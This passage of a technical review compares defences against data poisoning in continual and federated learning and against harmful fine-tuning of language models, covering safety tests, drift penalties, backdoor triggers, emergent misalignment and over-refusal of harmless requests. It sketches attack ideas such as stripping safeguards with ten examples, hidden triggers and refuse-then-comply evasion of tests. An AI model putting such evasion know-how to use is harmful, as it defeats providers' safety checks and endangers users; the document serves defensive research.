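*SacFL* has the highest accuracy in all four columns, but its lead over the best rival is only 1, 4, 2 and 8 percentage points. The combined spread of the top two results (the square root of the sum of their squared spreads) is about 4, 6, 5 and 7 points, so only the 8-point lead exceeds the noise, and barely. Leading in every column is still some evidence that *SacFL* is better, because if the four methods were equally good and the columns independent, it would do so only once in 256 times.

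These results don't show how much damage the defence prevents, because the comparison has no run without a defence and no run without an attack. The closest clean figures come from a separate experiment with three benign tasks, where *SacFL* finished with an accuracy of 0.64 on FashionMNIST and 0.30 on CIFAR-10. Compared with that FashionMNIST figure, label flipping reduced the defended model's accuracy by about three quarters, to 0.15, which is hardly better than guessing among ten classes. On CIFAR-10, however, the attacked model scored higher than the clean one. Poison is unlikely to have helped, so the two experiments probably measured accuracy at different times or over different tasks, which makes the FashionMNIST comparison unreliable too.

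The penalty's contribution is even less clear, because *SacFL* also switches to Krum after an alarm. The best evidence is its lead over Krum alone, which is 6, 4, 8 and 8 points. The penalty would account for that lead if the Krum runs also used saved decoders and averaged in earlier encoders, but Zhong and colleagues don't say whether those runs did. They measured the effect of removing only one component, the detector for new tasks. Training on the poisoned task with and without the penalty, under both plain averaging and Krum, would show how much the penalty contributes. A run that skipped the poisoned task would also be useful, since *SacFL* has to do better than that to justify training on the task.

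### More regularisation, more damage to earlier tasks

Pawlak and colleagues varied the strength of a penalty under attack and found that a stronger penalty increased the damage to earlier tasks. They used learning without forgetting, which matches the network's outputs rather than its features. As they raised the penalty's weight from 1 to 10, the loss on earlier tasks relative to a clean run grew from 3.1 to 7.1 points, while the loss on later tasks shrank from 12.6 to 7.4.

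The figures for a weight of 10 match the paper's main CIFAR-100 experiment, which blurred half the classes in the fourth of six tasks. If the runs with a weight of 1 used the same sequence, the five clean tasks lost an average of 6.9 points with a weight of 1 and 7.2 with a weight of 10. The stronger penalty moved the damage from later tasks to earlier ones without reducing it.

Pawlak and colleagues explain the result by plasticity, arguing that an attacker can do less to a model that can change less. This explanation fits the later tasks, but it also predicts a smaller loss on the earlier ones. The explanations below might account for the earlier tasks, but they are conjecture that nobody has tested in this experiment.

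The simplest explanation for the larger drop at the higher weight is that the model had more accuracy to lose. With a weight of 10, the attack reduced accuracy on the first three tasks from 30.6% to 23.5%, a drop of 23% relative to the clean value. Stronger regularisation raises clean accuracy on earlier tasks, so clean accuracy with a weight of 1 was presumably lower. If it was about 13%, the 3.1-point loss at that weight would be the same share. The attacked model would also still be more accurate on the earlier tasks with the stronger penalty, unless clean accuracy with the weaker one was above 26.6%.

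The penalty may also have preserved the wrong outputs. It made the network reproduce its old outputs on the new images, and half of the new classes were blurred. The old network had learned from sharp photographs, so its outputs for blurred ones were probably unreliable. Giving those outputs more weight could have distorted the features of sharp images.

A third possibility is that the penalty preserved the damage. Once the poisoned task is over, the learner uses the poisoned model as its teacher for the next task, and a heavier weight keeps later versions closer to it. Khan, Chandio and Anwar (2024), in *HYDRA-FL*, found a similar effect in federated learning. They studied two methods that pull each client towards the server's shared model, one by matching predictions and the other by matching features. More weight on the matching raised accuracy when every client was honest. When malicious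 clients had poisoned the shared model, more weight lowered accuracy, and both methods usually did worse than plain averaging. (They also give a formal argument, but it assumes the direction of the effect, so the evidence is in the experiments.)

*SacFL* should be less exposed to this last problem, because its reference is the encoder from the last benign task. But if the test misses an attack, the poisoned encoder becomes the reference for the next alarm. *SacFL* also applies its penalty only to flagged tasks, whereas Pawlak and colleagues applied theirs throughout the sequence, so the model's clean accuracy at the start of a flagged task doesn't depend on the penalty's weight. *SacFL* still has the problem with blurred images.

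### Restraining the directions an attacker can exploit

A defender can strengthen the penalty where an attack would do the most harm, rather than everywhere. Hu and Duan derive a regulariser of this kind for an attacker who can poison every task, but only with zero-mean noise and within a limited budget. Rejecting suspicious tasks wouldn't work against this attacker, because it could leave the model with nothing to learn from.

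The derivation is easiest to follow in a linear model, taking one direction of parameter space at a time. Suppose the model's expected squared error in some direction is $R$. In training on the next task, the model keeps a share $c$ of its old value and takes the rest from the new data. Its error afterwards is

$$R' = c^2R+(1-c)^2\,\frac{\sigma^2+m}{\gamma},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the ordinary noise, $m$ is the variance that the attacker adds, and $\gamma$ measures how much information the new data contain about this direction. The attacker does most harm where $(1-c)^2/\gamma$ is largest. In such a direction, the data contain little information but the model still moves a long way to fit them.

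Take $R$, $\sigma^2$ and $\gamma$ all equal to 1, and an attacker who can add a variance of 3:

| Regulariser | Share of old value kept | Error after a clean task | Error after a poisoned task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| Robust | 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.80 |

The ordinary regulariser, which Hu and Duan treat as equivalent to EWC, gives the lowest error on clean data, but under attack it leaves the model worse than before the task. With the robust regulariser, the model still improves a little under attack but learns less from a clean task. When there are many directions, the robust regulariser increases the penalty on the most exploitable ones until an attacker would gain equally from any of them.

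To set the regulariser, the defender has to estimate the attacker's budget, and overestimating it slows learning from clean data. The theoretical advantage is also limited. In the special case Hu and Duan analyse, the attack's contribution to the error shrinks in proportion to $1/T$ under both regularisers, and the faster convergence they describe for the robust one comes only from a better constant factor.

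The researchers tested the regulariser on the CIFAR-100 sequence from their detection experiment, this time with every task open to attack. With it, the linear classifier learned faster and lost less accuracy than with EWC. The regulariser acts on parameters, so a defender would have to adapt it to limit representation drift.

### Replay under rare and frequent attacks

Hu and Duan also compared EWC with a version of iCaRL, a replay method. On CIFAR-100 they stored five examples per class, so a full memory held 500 images, as many as one task contained.

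When the attacker poisoned only 10 of the 100 tasks, replay did better than EWC. Hu and Duan attribute this to the clean examples stopping the model from drifting all the way in the attacker's direction. This agrees with the memory-buffer results of Pawlak and colleagues, though here the memory was not guaranteed to stay clean.

When the attacker could poison every task, replay did much worse than EWC. Hu and Duan attribute this to replay's lack of a regularisation term, which they say made the model more sensitive to well-chosen noise. Poisoned examples may also have entered the memory, and the learner would then have trained on them repeatedly.

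The two experiments differ in more than the frequency of attacks. The rare attack was the shift of 10 per feature that the detector caught. The frequent attack was limited to a total squared change of 2,000 per task, about 19,000 times smaller than the rare attack's, but the attacker chose its direction to do the most damage and designed it separately for each learner. The results therefore don't establish that frequency alone determines which method is better.

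A defender can also easily combine replay with the penalty. Hu and Duan ran replay without a penalty to isolate the effect of replay.

### The cost to later learning

In *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, Si and Qin (2026) tested that combination on benign tasks. They trained a ResNet-18 on 20 tasks of five ImageNet classes each and stored 300 images per class. With replay alone, the network stayed accurate on earlier tasks even though its features for the first task's images kept drifting. With a very strong EWC penalty, the features hardly moved, but the network learned later tasks poorly.

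They then added a drift penalty to replay. For an image $x$ from the first task, it is

$$\lambda_a\,\frac{\lVert r(x)-r_1(x)\rVert^2}{\text{average of }\lVert r_1\rVert^2},$$

where $r_1(x)$ is the network's representation just after the first task and $r(x)$ is the current one. They averaged this over a fixed set of images and over two of the network's later stages. As they increased $\lambda_a$, the features drifted less and accuracy on the first task stayed the same, but the network became worse at learning new tasks. The penalty used real images from the old task, so better images don't remove this cost.

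In this experiment the penalty had a downside and no visible benefit, because replay was already protecting the first task. Si and Qin's network kept training its output layer on stored examples, so that layer could adjust as the features drifted. The saved decoders in *SacFL* are frozen, so a defender who relies on them has to limit drift. Keeping enough old images to refit the decoders regularly could allow more drift.

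How much the penalty hinders learning also depends on when it is active. Si and Qin applied it during all 19 later tasks, while *SacFL* applies it only after an alarm. If the alarm is right, failing to learn the task matters little. The penalty is mainly harmful after false alarms, and probably most harmful when they occur early in the sequence. According to *EFC++* (2025), a model that starts with a small first task must change its encoder substantially to learn later ones, and a feature penalty limits these changes.

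A more selective penalty might cost less. Zhu, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *From Joint Risk to Decision Invariance*, mainly penalise drift that would change the old classifier's decisions. If $\delta$ is the change in an image's features and the columns of $V$ are the directions that the classifier uses to tell old classes apart, the penalty is

$$\lambda_1\lVert V^{\top}\delta\rVert^2+\lambda_2\lVert (I-VV^{\top})\delta\rVert^2,$$

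with a mild weight $\lambda_2$ on everything else. A classifier with $K$ classes has at most $K-1$ such directions. Protecting them worked far better than protecting the same number of random directions. The complete method, which also corrects stored class statistics and retrains the classifier after each task, added only 1.39% to training time on one dataset.

A defender with saved decoders can find these directions from the differences between each decoder's class weights. With only a few decoders, this leaves the encoder a lot of room to learn, but it also gives attackers more room to plant a backdoor or spoil features that later tasks need. Zhu and colleagues didn't test their penalty against poison.

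### Reject, roll back, inspect or constrain

After an alarm, the defender can reject the task, quarantine it for inspection, or train on it under the penalty. If the alarm comes after training, rejecting the task means rolling the model back to a checkpoint.

Let $p$ be the probability that the task is poisoned. Losing a benign task costs $V$, learning it badly under the penalty costs $v$, and a poisoned task does damage $d$ despite the penalty. The expected cost is $(1-p)V$ for rejecting the task and $(1-p)v+pd$ for training under the penalty. The penalty is the better choice if

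$$\frac{p}{1-p}<\frac{V-v}{d}.$$

Suppose that $V=10$, $v=4$ and $d=3$, and that inspection costs 2 and always gives the right answer. The probabilities below are the shares of correct alarms in the earlier example, for the accuracy test alone, the activation detector alone, and both together.

| Chance that the task is poisoned | Reject | Train under penalty | Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | 4.2 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
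| 76% | 2.4 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| 98% | 0.2 | 3.0 | 2.0 |

Rejecting a task is best when the alarm is almost certainly right, or when the task is easy to replace. It is also safer if a backdoor is a serious concern, since $d$ may then be very large and a drift penalty can help preserve an existing backdoor. If most tasks set off the alarm, rejecting them all would stop the model from learning. The threshold may be wrong, which rehearsals on trusted tasks would show. If the attacks are real and consist of zero-mean noise, a robust regulariser can help. If they shift the data persistently in one direction, regularisation has no guarantee, and the defender needs trusted data or a different supplier.

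If the defender discovers the poison late, rolling back is usually worthwhile when few tasks would be lost, the damage is severe, or the defender can retrain on saved data. Otherwise, it makes sense to try refitting the old decoders first.

Quarantine is the best default for a valuable task that can wait. The defender keeps the new encoder out of the shared model and examines the data. If 5% of the labels are wrong, checking 60 random images gives a 95% chance of finding at least one error. Checking labels won't expose clean-label poison, so the defender should also train a separate copy for a few more epochs and repeat the tests. In a federated system, the client's owner has to check the images.

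The defender should quarantine tasks more readily when a missed attack would do more harm. An undetected poisoned task damages the model and can also distort later decisions, because its encoder becomes the reference for the penalty and its decoder joins the set used for testing. In a malware scanner, where one missed attack could do great harm, it makes sense to set a low threshold for quarantine and a higher one for rejection. If inspection takes days and every task brings classes that users need at once, the delays caused by a low threshold may do more harm than it prevents.

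Training under the penalty is most useful when the defender can't delay or skip the task and the evidence of poisoning is moderate. For example, a security camera may have to recognise new objects today and be unable to send its images to anyone. The server should keep testing the encoder on private proxy images during this training, and stop training if accuracy on earlier tasks falls too far.

*SacFL* loses much of this benefit because it doesn't store the decoder of a flagged task. The device can use that decoder only until the next task begins. After that, only the flagged task's effect on the encoder remains, and rejecting the task would have protected earlier tasks better. A defender who trains under the penalty should save the decoder and mark it as suspect.

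With separate decoders, the defender can also freeze the encoder and train only a new decoder on the suspicious task. Earlier tasks are then unaffected, whatever the data contain, and the defender can delete the new decoder if the task turns out to be poisoned. The new decoder's accuracy may be poor because it relies on features the encoder learned for other tasks. If the task turns out to be benign, the defender can unfreeze the encoder and train on the task normally, provided the data are still available.

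## The test and the penalty in language model fine-tuning

A company that lets customers fine-tune its language model has much the same problem as the server in *SacFL*. The earlier task is safety training, in which the company teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, and the new task is the job a customer then uploads data to adapt it to. To run the degradation test, the company sends the tuned model harmful requests and counts how many it now answers.

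An attack can succeed with very little data. According to a policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, an early experiment removed the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten training examples, for less than $0.20.

The correspondence isn't exact, because a language model has no separate decoder for safety. One output layer turns the final hidden state, the model's features for the text so far, into a score for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Requests don't come with task labels, so the model has to identify the ones it should refuse. The damage is easier to contain, though, because each customer gets a separate copy of the model and the company can decline to release a bad one.

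### What providers test

OpenAI's developer guide *Supervised fine-tuning* describes a test of this kind. After training, OpenAI evaluates the model in 13 safety categories, such as self-harm instructions and advice on illegal acts. Each category has its own pass threshold, and OpenAI blocks deployment if too many examples fail in any category. OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning service, which no longer accepts new users. Microsoft screens the customer's training data first, then evaluates the tuned model for harmful responses before the customer can deploy it.

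Separate thresholds avoid the dilution caused by averaging. They also limit the number of failures, which suits safety better than limiting the relative loss of accuracy, as *SacFL* does. If a model goes from answering 1% of harmful requests to answering 4%, its refusal rate falls from 99% to 96%, a relative loss of only 3%, but it gives four times as many harmful answers.

OpenAI's customers can also fine-tune a model they have already tuned. A company that allows this should apply fixed limits and also compare each new version with the original safe model. If it compared each version only with the previous one, a series of small losses could all pass.

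Safety scores are noisy, however. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) examines 150 tuned checkpoints from two base models, varying details that shouldn't matter much, such as the random seed, and finds that fine-tuning made the evaluations less consistent. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a user reported that a dataset that had passed later failed with the same seed and settings. Someone replied that OpenAI had released an update to stop this from happening again. One user's report is weak evidence, but a provider needs to repeat its calibration whenever it changes the test.

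Screening the data isn't enough, because an attacker can write examples that are harmful only by implication. In *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) gave an auditing agent the dataset and the model from before and after tuning, and asked it for a risk score. They tested the agent on eight strong attacks and showed that it can detect harmful fine-tuning before deployment. The agent can look for suspicious behaviour that a fixed list of test questions would miss.

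### Safety loss as forgetting

In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) treat the loss of safety as catastrophic forgetting and try to prevent it with methods from continual learning. They trained three small language models on 10,000 prompts, half of them harmful requests with refusals and half harmless requests that look harmful. They then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics, on classifying film reviews as positive or negative, or on writing code. In some runs, 10% of the fine-tuning data consisted of harmful requests with compliant answers.

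The methods differ mainly in whether they use stored safety examples:

- Dark experience replay (DER) stores safety prompts with the original model's output scores, and penalises changes in those scores.
- Refresh Learning replays stored safety examples and adds a step that deliberately forgets unimportant information.
- A-GEM corrects any training step that would raise the loss on stored safety examples.
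- Learning without forgetting, in the version used here, penalises changes in the final hidden state on the customer's data. This makes it closer to the penalty in *SacFL* than the original output-matching method is.
- EWC penalises changes to important parameters, and MagMax merges the weights of the safety-trained and customer-trained models afterwards.

They compared these with three defences designed for language models. SafeInstr mixes safety examples into the customer's data, Lisa alternates between the two kinds of data while limiting changes in the weights, and SafeLoRA corrects the weights after training. The table gives LLaMA2-7B's attack success rates, which are the percentages of harmful requests that received an unsafe answer. A dash means they didn't report the combination.

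| Method | Maths, clean | Reviews, clean | Code, clean | Maths, poisoned | Reviews, poisoned | Code, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 66.0 | 6.2 | 46.4 | 76.7 | 78.3 | 86.9 |
| Refresh Learning | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | – | – | – |
| DER | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 5.9 | 1.7 |
| A-GEM | 0.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 16.6 | 15.0 | 6.8 |
| Learning without forgetting | 2.7 | 2.1 | 4.3 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 4.3 |
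| MagMax | 16.0 | 2.2 | 9.3 | – | – | – |
| EWC | 44.8 | 1.6 | 8.7 | – | – | – |
| Lisa | 0 | – | – | 1.8 | 6.6 | 1.2 |
| SafeInstr | – | – | – | 5.8 | 6.4 | 7.2 |
| SafeLoRA | – | – | – | 24.4 | 72.4 | 35.5 |

After plain fine-tuning, a safety test can be poor at separating poisoning from ordinary forgetting. With film reviews the difference was clear: the model answered 6.2% of harmful requests after training on harmless data and 78.3% after training on poisoned data. With mathematics, the rates were 66.0% and 76.7%. If the original model refused nearly everything, the 40% threshold from *SacFL* would flag the clean mathematics and code as attacks. A provider can still block all of these models, since one that answers two thirds of harmful requests is unfit for release whatever the customer intended, but it shouldn't accuse a customer of an attack on this evidence.

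Among the continual learning methods, the three that use stored safety examples did best on clean data, followed by learning without forgetting, MagMax and EWC. With 10% poison, DER, Lisa and learning without forgetting were about equally safe. Alssum and colleagues rank DER first overall because it kept more task accuracy than its closest rivals in most settings and held up better with more poison. These are the attack success rates after training on mathematics:

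| Method | 10% poison | 20% poison | 30% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 76.7 | 83.3 | 84.8 |
| DER | 2.3 | 3.5 | 4.8 |
| Lisa | 1.8 | 3.9 | 7.1 |
| Learning without forgetting | 2.7 | 55.6 | 59.9 |

The jump for learning without forgetting, from 2.7% to 55.6%, is suspiciously sharp. Its rates in the first table are also identical for clean and poisoned data on all three tasks, which is unlikely to happen by chance, so one set may be a copying error. If the poisoned figures are wrong, the method may have started to fail at 10% poison. That would fit its rates of 12.5% on Mistral-7B and 11.1% on Gemma-2B, apparently with 10% poison, compared with 7.1% and 4.0% for DER.

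Alssum and colleagues attribute the failure to the difficulty of distillation when the new data look very different from the original model's training data. Learning without forgetting also measures drift on examples that the customer chooses, whereas DER measures it on prompts that the provider has stored and an attacker can't change. DER also works with few stored prompts, since cutting their number from 250 to 50 raised the attack success rate only from 2.3% to 3.5%.

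DER makes the model safer but also makes it refuse more harmless requests. After poisoned training on mathematics, the model refused 14.4% of harmless requests that looked harmful, compared with 1.3% after plain fine-tuning, 3.0% with learning without forgetting and 18.0% with Lisa. A test of only harmful requests can't detect this, and a model could pass it by refusing too much, so a provider should also test harmless requests of this kind.

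### Narrow training, broad damage

Fine-tuning can also damage a model's behaviour on questions unrelated to the new data. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained models to write code with hidden security flaws and found that some of them then gave harmful answers to everyday questions, such as suggestions of self-harm. They called this emergent misalignment.

Researchers still disagree about the cause. Forgetting may be part of it, since training on harmless data sometimes produces a weaker version of the effect. Researchers have also found directions in a model's features that correspond to an "evil" character, and narrow training seems to activate them. Another proposal is that becoming generally misaligned takes smaller weight changes than learning to misbehave in only one domain. A penalty that preserves old behaviour makes most sense if forgetting is the main cause, but it could help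 in the other cases too.

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues tested several such penalties on Qwen2.5-7B in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2026). They used four datasets of subtly harmful answers about code, law, medicine and security. After training, they asked the model general questions and had another language model score the answers. They counted an answer as misaligned if it was both harmful and coherent.

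Two of the penalties correspond to ones used in image classifiers. The KL penalty limits changes in the model's output probabilities:

$$L=L_{\text{new}}+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\text{tuned model},\text{original model}).$$

LDIFS, a method that Mukhoti and colleagues originally proposed to stop models from losing concepts during fine-tuning, limits changes in features:

$$L=L_{\text{new}}+\lambda\lVert x-x_0\rVert^2,$$

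where $x$ and $x_0$ join together the features from every fifth layer of the tuned and original models. Both penalties use only the customer's data.

The alternative, which the researchers call interleaving, was to mix in 5% harmless questions with helpful answers. They either chose these examples at random or selected ones to which deliberately misaligned models assigned a much lower probability than the aligned model did. They removed refusals from the selected set because these had made the tuned model's answers less coherent. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers to general questions, and its last column gives the percentage of bad answers to legal questions.

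| Defence | Code | Legal | Medical | Security | Legal questions after legal training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.01 | 25.29 | 19.75 | 26.25 | 22.73 |
| KL penalty | 0.38 | 2.21 | 1.58 | 2.04 | 8.73 |
| LDIFS | 3.64 | 26.75 | 20.21 | 24.42 | 22.03 |
| Random harmless examples | 0.58 | 2.33 | 4.42 | 1.38 | 21.20 |
| Selected harmless examples | 0.30 | 0.79 | 1.48 | 1.26 | 21.73 |

Each result comes from a single run, so small differences mean little. For example, the legal figure for the KL penalty at the same strength is 2.21% here but 2.96% in another of the paper's tables. The gap between the KL penalty and LDIFS is far too large for such variation to explain.

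The LDIFS penalty was probably too weak to restrain the model at all, so these results don't show that limiting feature drift doesn't work. The results were almost the same at every strength from 0.01 to 1.0, the highest Kaczér and colleagues tried. The penalty had no benefit, but it also hardly affected learning on harmless tasks. They didn't report how far the features moved, which would have shown whether the penalty was restraining the model.

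The last column shows that a model can pass a general safety test and still give dangerous advice in the customer's own field. With selected harmless examples, the model gave misaligned answers to only 0.79% of general questions, but its legal advice was nearly as bad as with no defence. Kaczér and colleagues count this as a success, because they want customers to be able to train narrow behaviour that differs from the original model's. A provider worried about poison, however, also needs test questions from the customer's field.

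### What the KL penalty prevents a model from learning

Kaczér and colleagues invented an arithmetic task with redefined symbols to measure how much the KL penalty harms honest customers. In one version, plus and times swap meanings, so $(4+2)\times(4\div2)-2$ comes to 8 instead of 10. Plain fine-tuning reached 30% accuracy on this version, while the model with the KL penalty stayed at 0%. On two harder versions, the penalized model scored 1% and 0%, compared with 34% and 38% for plain fine-tuning. The penalty did no harm on ordinary arithmetic.

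The penalty also did no harm on a more realistic task, answering questions about texts in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. The model scored 0% before fine-tuning, 41.6% after plain fine-tuning and 44.6% after fine-tuning with the KL penalty. Both tasks require new knowledge, but the arithmetic task also requires the model to reject answers it was probably very confident about. It may have had no strong expectations about Faroese, which would explain the difference, though the experiment doesn't test this.

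The penalty's weight, 0.1, sounds too small to block learning completely. Suppose that the old model is certain of the ordinary answer, that the loss averages both terms over the same tokens, and that it takes the KL divergence in the same direction as *SacFL*. If the new model gives the redefined answer probability $q$, its loss is

$$-\log q-0.1\log(1-q),$$

which is lowest at $q=1/1.1$, or about 91%. The real penalty was evidently stronger than this calculation suggests, perhaps because the code computes it differently, or the model was still far from the balance point when training ended. Either way, a defender should tune the weight on a few harmless tasks and not copy it from a paper.

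Interleaving didn't block learning on either task, and it needed only 5% more training data. In a reinforcement learning experiment, a smaller model was trained on school mathematics. Its accuracy rose from 66% to 91% without a defence, and to between 89% and 94% with interleaved examples. With a KL penalty, accuracy rose to 88% at a weight of 0.1 but fell to 61% at a weight of 1.0.

But interleaving isn't always safer than the KL penalty. On Qwen2.5-32B, a larger version of the same model, misaligned answers averaged 2.8% over the four datasets with the KL penalty and 4.5% when interleaving 5% of selected examples. On the 7B model, the averages were 1.6% with the KL penalty and 1.0% with interleaving. Raising the share of selected examples to 50% reduced the larger model's misaligned answers to below 1% on the code, legal and medical data, but increased the amount of training by half.

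### Harmful behaviour without growing drift

The view that fine-tuning makes models unsafe by moving their internal features, or embeddings, comes from *Vaccine* (Huang, Hu and Liu, 2024), a defence applied during safety training, before any customer data arrive. *Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) explains that *Vaccine* disturbs the embeddings while the model learns to refuse, so that refusals survive later drift. It also notes that such protection is fixed in advance and may not withstand long training or a high learning rate.

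In *Safety Anchor*, Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) tested the underlying idea by training a language model on harmful examples while penalising changes in its features across all layers. Between two points in training, the drift stayed near 35, but the harmfulness score (the percentage of responses that a moderation model flags) rose from 12 to 59. Training on harmless examples without the penalty produced more drift than this.

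This is a problem for any detector that relies on the size of the drift. A threshold low enough to detect the harmful training would also have flagged the harmless run. The drift was about the same at both points, so no threshold on it could distinguish the fairly safe model from the dangerous one. The accuracy test would have distinguished them easily.

The distance between the old and new weights was no more informative. In a similar experiment that penalized this distance, the distance fell from 0.90 to 0.88 while the harmfulness score rose from 8 to 73.

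Drift could still matter despite these results. Lu and colleagues don't say which inputs they used to measure it. If these were mostly ordinary text, the features for harmful requests could have moved much further than the average. Even for harmful requests, the average distance doesn't capture direction, and a movement of length 35 may destroy refusals or leave them intact depending on its direction. The experiment also doesn't reproduce *Vaccine*, which trains a model to tolerate drift rather than penalising it during fine-tuning. But *Vaccine* did poorly in a separate comparison too. With 10% poison and twenty passes through the data, the average harmfulness score over four tasks was 62.5 with *Vaccine* and 70.7 without a defence.

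Lu and colleagues propose a much more specific penalty. The provider stores a few harmful requests, called anchors, and records the original model's final hidden state for each. During fine-tuning, the loss includes

$$\frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert h(x_i)-h_0(x_i)\rVert^2,$$

where $x_i$ is one of the $N$ anchors and $h_0$ and $h$ are the old and new hidden states. With eight anchors, the average harmfulness score fell from 70.7 to 5.7, and average performance on the customers' tasks was unchanged at about 78%. A single anchor brought the score on film reviews down to about 6.

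The penalty's effect depends heavily on which layer it constrains. When they applied it to one intermediate layer at a time, the score stayed above 50, even at layer 30 of 32. At the last layer, it dropped to 5.8. They attribute this to later layers being able to undo a constraint on an earlier one, but only the output layer follows the final hidden state. The bound on drift for a linear decoder applies almost directly here. If the final hidden state for a harmful request barely moves and the output layer stays fixed, the scores for the next token can barely change.

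That guarantee covers only the anchors, and only the hidden state at the end of the request, which determines how the answer begins. A model that has begun to refuse usually keeps refusing, but an attacker could train it to start with a refusal and then comply. Lu and colleagues don't test this attack.

The paper explains why a single anchor works by showing that other harmful requests lie close to it in feature space. Their average squared distance from the anchor is about 2.5, compared with 6.8 for harmless text. But the harmless text came from film reviews, which don't resemble requests. Harmless questions about dangerous subjects would be a fairer comparison, and would show whether the penalty makes the model refuse too much.

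The anchor penalty also worked against a backdoor. After poisoned training without a defence, the model gave harmful answers to 3.2% of ordinary harmful requests and to 65.7% of those containing the trigger. A provider who tested only ordinary requests would probably have released the model. With the penalty, the rates fell to 1.8% and 4.7%, although the anchors didn't contain the trigger. But the result covers only one simple trigger, which the attacker had attached to requests much like the anchors.

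### Constraining weights, activations or both

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, argue that a defender has to constrain both the weights and the activations. They consider a single layer that multiplies its input $h$ by weights $W$ and applies a function $f$. If fine-tuning changes these by $\Delta h$ and $\Delta W$, the output changes by approximately

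$$\Delta y\approx f'(W_0h_0)\odot\bigl(W_0\,\Delta h+\Delta W\,h_0\bigr),$$

where the subscript 0 marks the original values and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. Holding the weights still removes the second term, but the output can still change because the input has changed. Holding the activations still removes the first term, but only for the inputs on which the defender measured them. On other harmful requests, the new weights can do anything.

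Each layer's input is the output of the layers below it, so if no weights changed, the activations for a given request couldn't change either. But small weight changes can compound across layers. If each of 32 layers amplifies some feature by 2% more than before, that feature ends up nearly twice as large. A limit on weight changes would therefore have to be very tight to guarantee safety, and would leave the model little room to learn.

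The argument about activations is stronger, but the problem it points to comes from the choice of inputs. If a defender could hold the final hidden state fixed for every harmful request, and the output layer didn't change, constraining the weights would add nothing. Nobody can list every harmful request, so constraining the weights may help with those left out.

Coupled Weight and Activation Constraints measures both kinds of change on stored harmful requests. It removes the part of each weight update that would alter a layer's output on those requests, so that the remaining update $\Delta W$ satisfies $\Delta W X\approx0$, where the columns of $X$ are the layer's inputs. It also penalises changes in selected features associated with refusal. The method finds these features by training a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents the activations as a long list of features, only a few of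 which are active at once.

After fine-tuning on harmless data for three tasks, the average harmfulness score fell as follows:

| Model | Plain fine-tuning | Both constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 52.5 | 10.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 66.0 | 9.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 64.5 | 24.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42.2 | 10.1 |

When half of the film review data were harmful, the score on Llama-2-7B was 30.8 with the method and 82.0 without a defence. High learning rates weakened the method considerably, and the score reached 68 in one such test.

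Either constraint alone beat most of the rival defences, and the combination did best. The experiments therefore support using both, but calling one alone "insufficient" is too strong if that means useless. The provider needs access to the weights and a good sparse autoencoder, which takes a lot of computation to train. Peng and colleagues tested only models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and used mostly explicit harmful requests.

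### Size, direction or inputs

The size of the drift is clearly a poor guide. The following table suggests that penalties work better when they measure change on stored safety prompts. Unless otherwise noted, the percentages are the share of answers that were harmful after training with 20% poison.

| What the penalty holds in place | Measured on the customer's data | Measured on stored safety prompts |
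|---|---|---|
| Outputs | KL penalty: under 3% misaligned on entirely bad data, but blocks some learning | DER: 3.5% |
| Final hidden state | Learning without forgetting: 55.6% | Anchor penalty: 8.2% |
| Intermediate features | LDIFS: no visible effect on entirely bad data | One layer at a time: above 50% with 10% poison |

The middle row comes closest to a direct comparison. Both methods penalise the squared change in the final hidden state, but they measure that change on different inputs. They also differ in the model, the customer's task, the strength of the penalty and the length of training, so the inputs may not account for the whole gap. A proper test would fine-tune one model twice on the same poisoned data with the same penalty, computed on the poisoned data in one run and on stored harmful requests in the other. None of these papers reports that experiment.

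A penalty computed on the customer's data can work if it acts on outputs and is strong enough, as the KL penalty shows. But it then prevents the model from learning much of what the data contain, good or bad. Computing the penalty on stored prompts instead lets the provider protect refusals while leaving the model freer to change elsewhere.

Direction matters too, but it's hard to know in advance which directions to protect. Kaczér and colleagues also tried adding an "evil" direction to the model's features during training, so that training would push the weights less in that direction. Misaligned answers after legal training fell from 25.29% to 1.00%. But the same method badly damaged the reinforcement learning runs, where accuracy ended at 38% with the strength chosen for the other experiments. Lu and colleagues found that harmful training succeeded in each of eight randomly chosen, narrow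 sets of weight directions, so blocking a few known bad ones is unlikely to be enough. Directions are easier to identify at the output, because the output layer's weights show which changes favour one token over another.

The size of these effects depends heavily on the experiment. With 10% poison in film review data, Lisa scored 6.6 when Alssum and colleagues tested it with three passes through the data, and 52.5 when Lu and colleagues tested it with twenty passes and a different model. Plain fine-tuning on clean film reviews scored 6.2 in one study and 59.9 in the tests of Peng and colleagues, although both started from 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. *SafeTuneBed* (Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla, 2025) looked at 24 recent defences and found that over 60% had a combination of datasets that no other defence shared. A provider choosing between defences has to run its own comparison,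 with training at least as long as its customers will use.

It should also keep the prompts in its penalty separate from those in its test, as the server should with its proxy images. Even different requests from the same collection may be too similar to count as separate. An attacker could also train the model to comply only with requests in a code or an uncommon language, which may lie far from every prompt in the penalty and the test.
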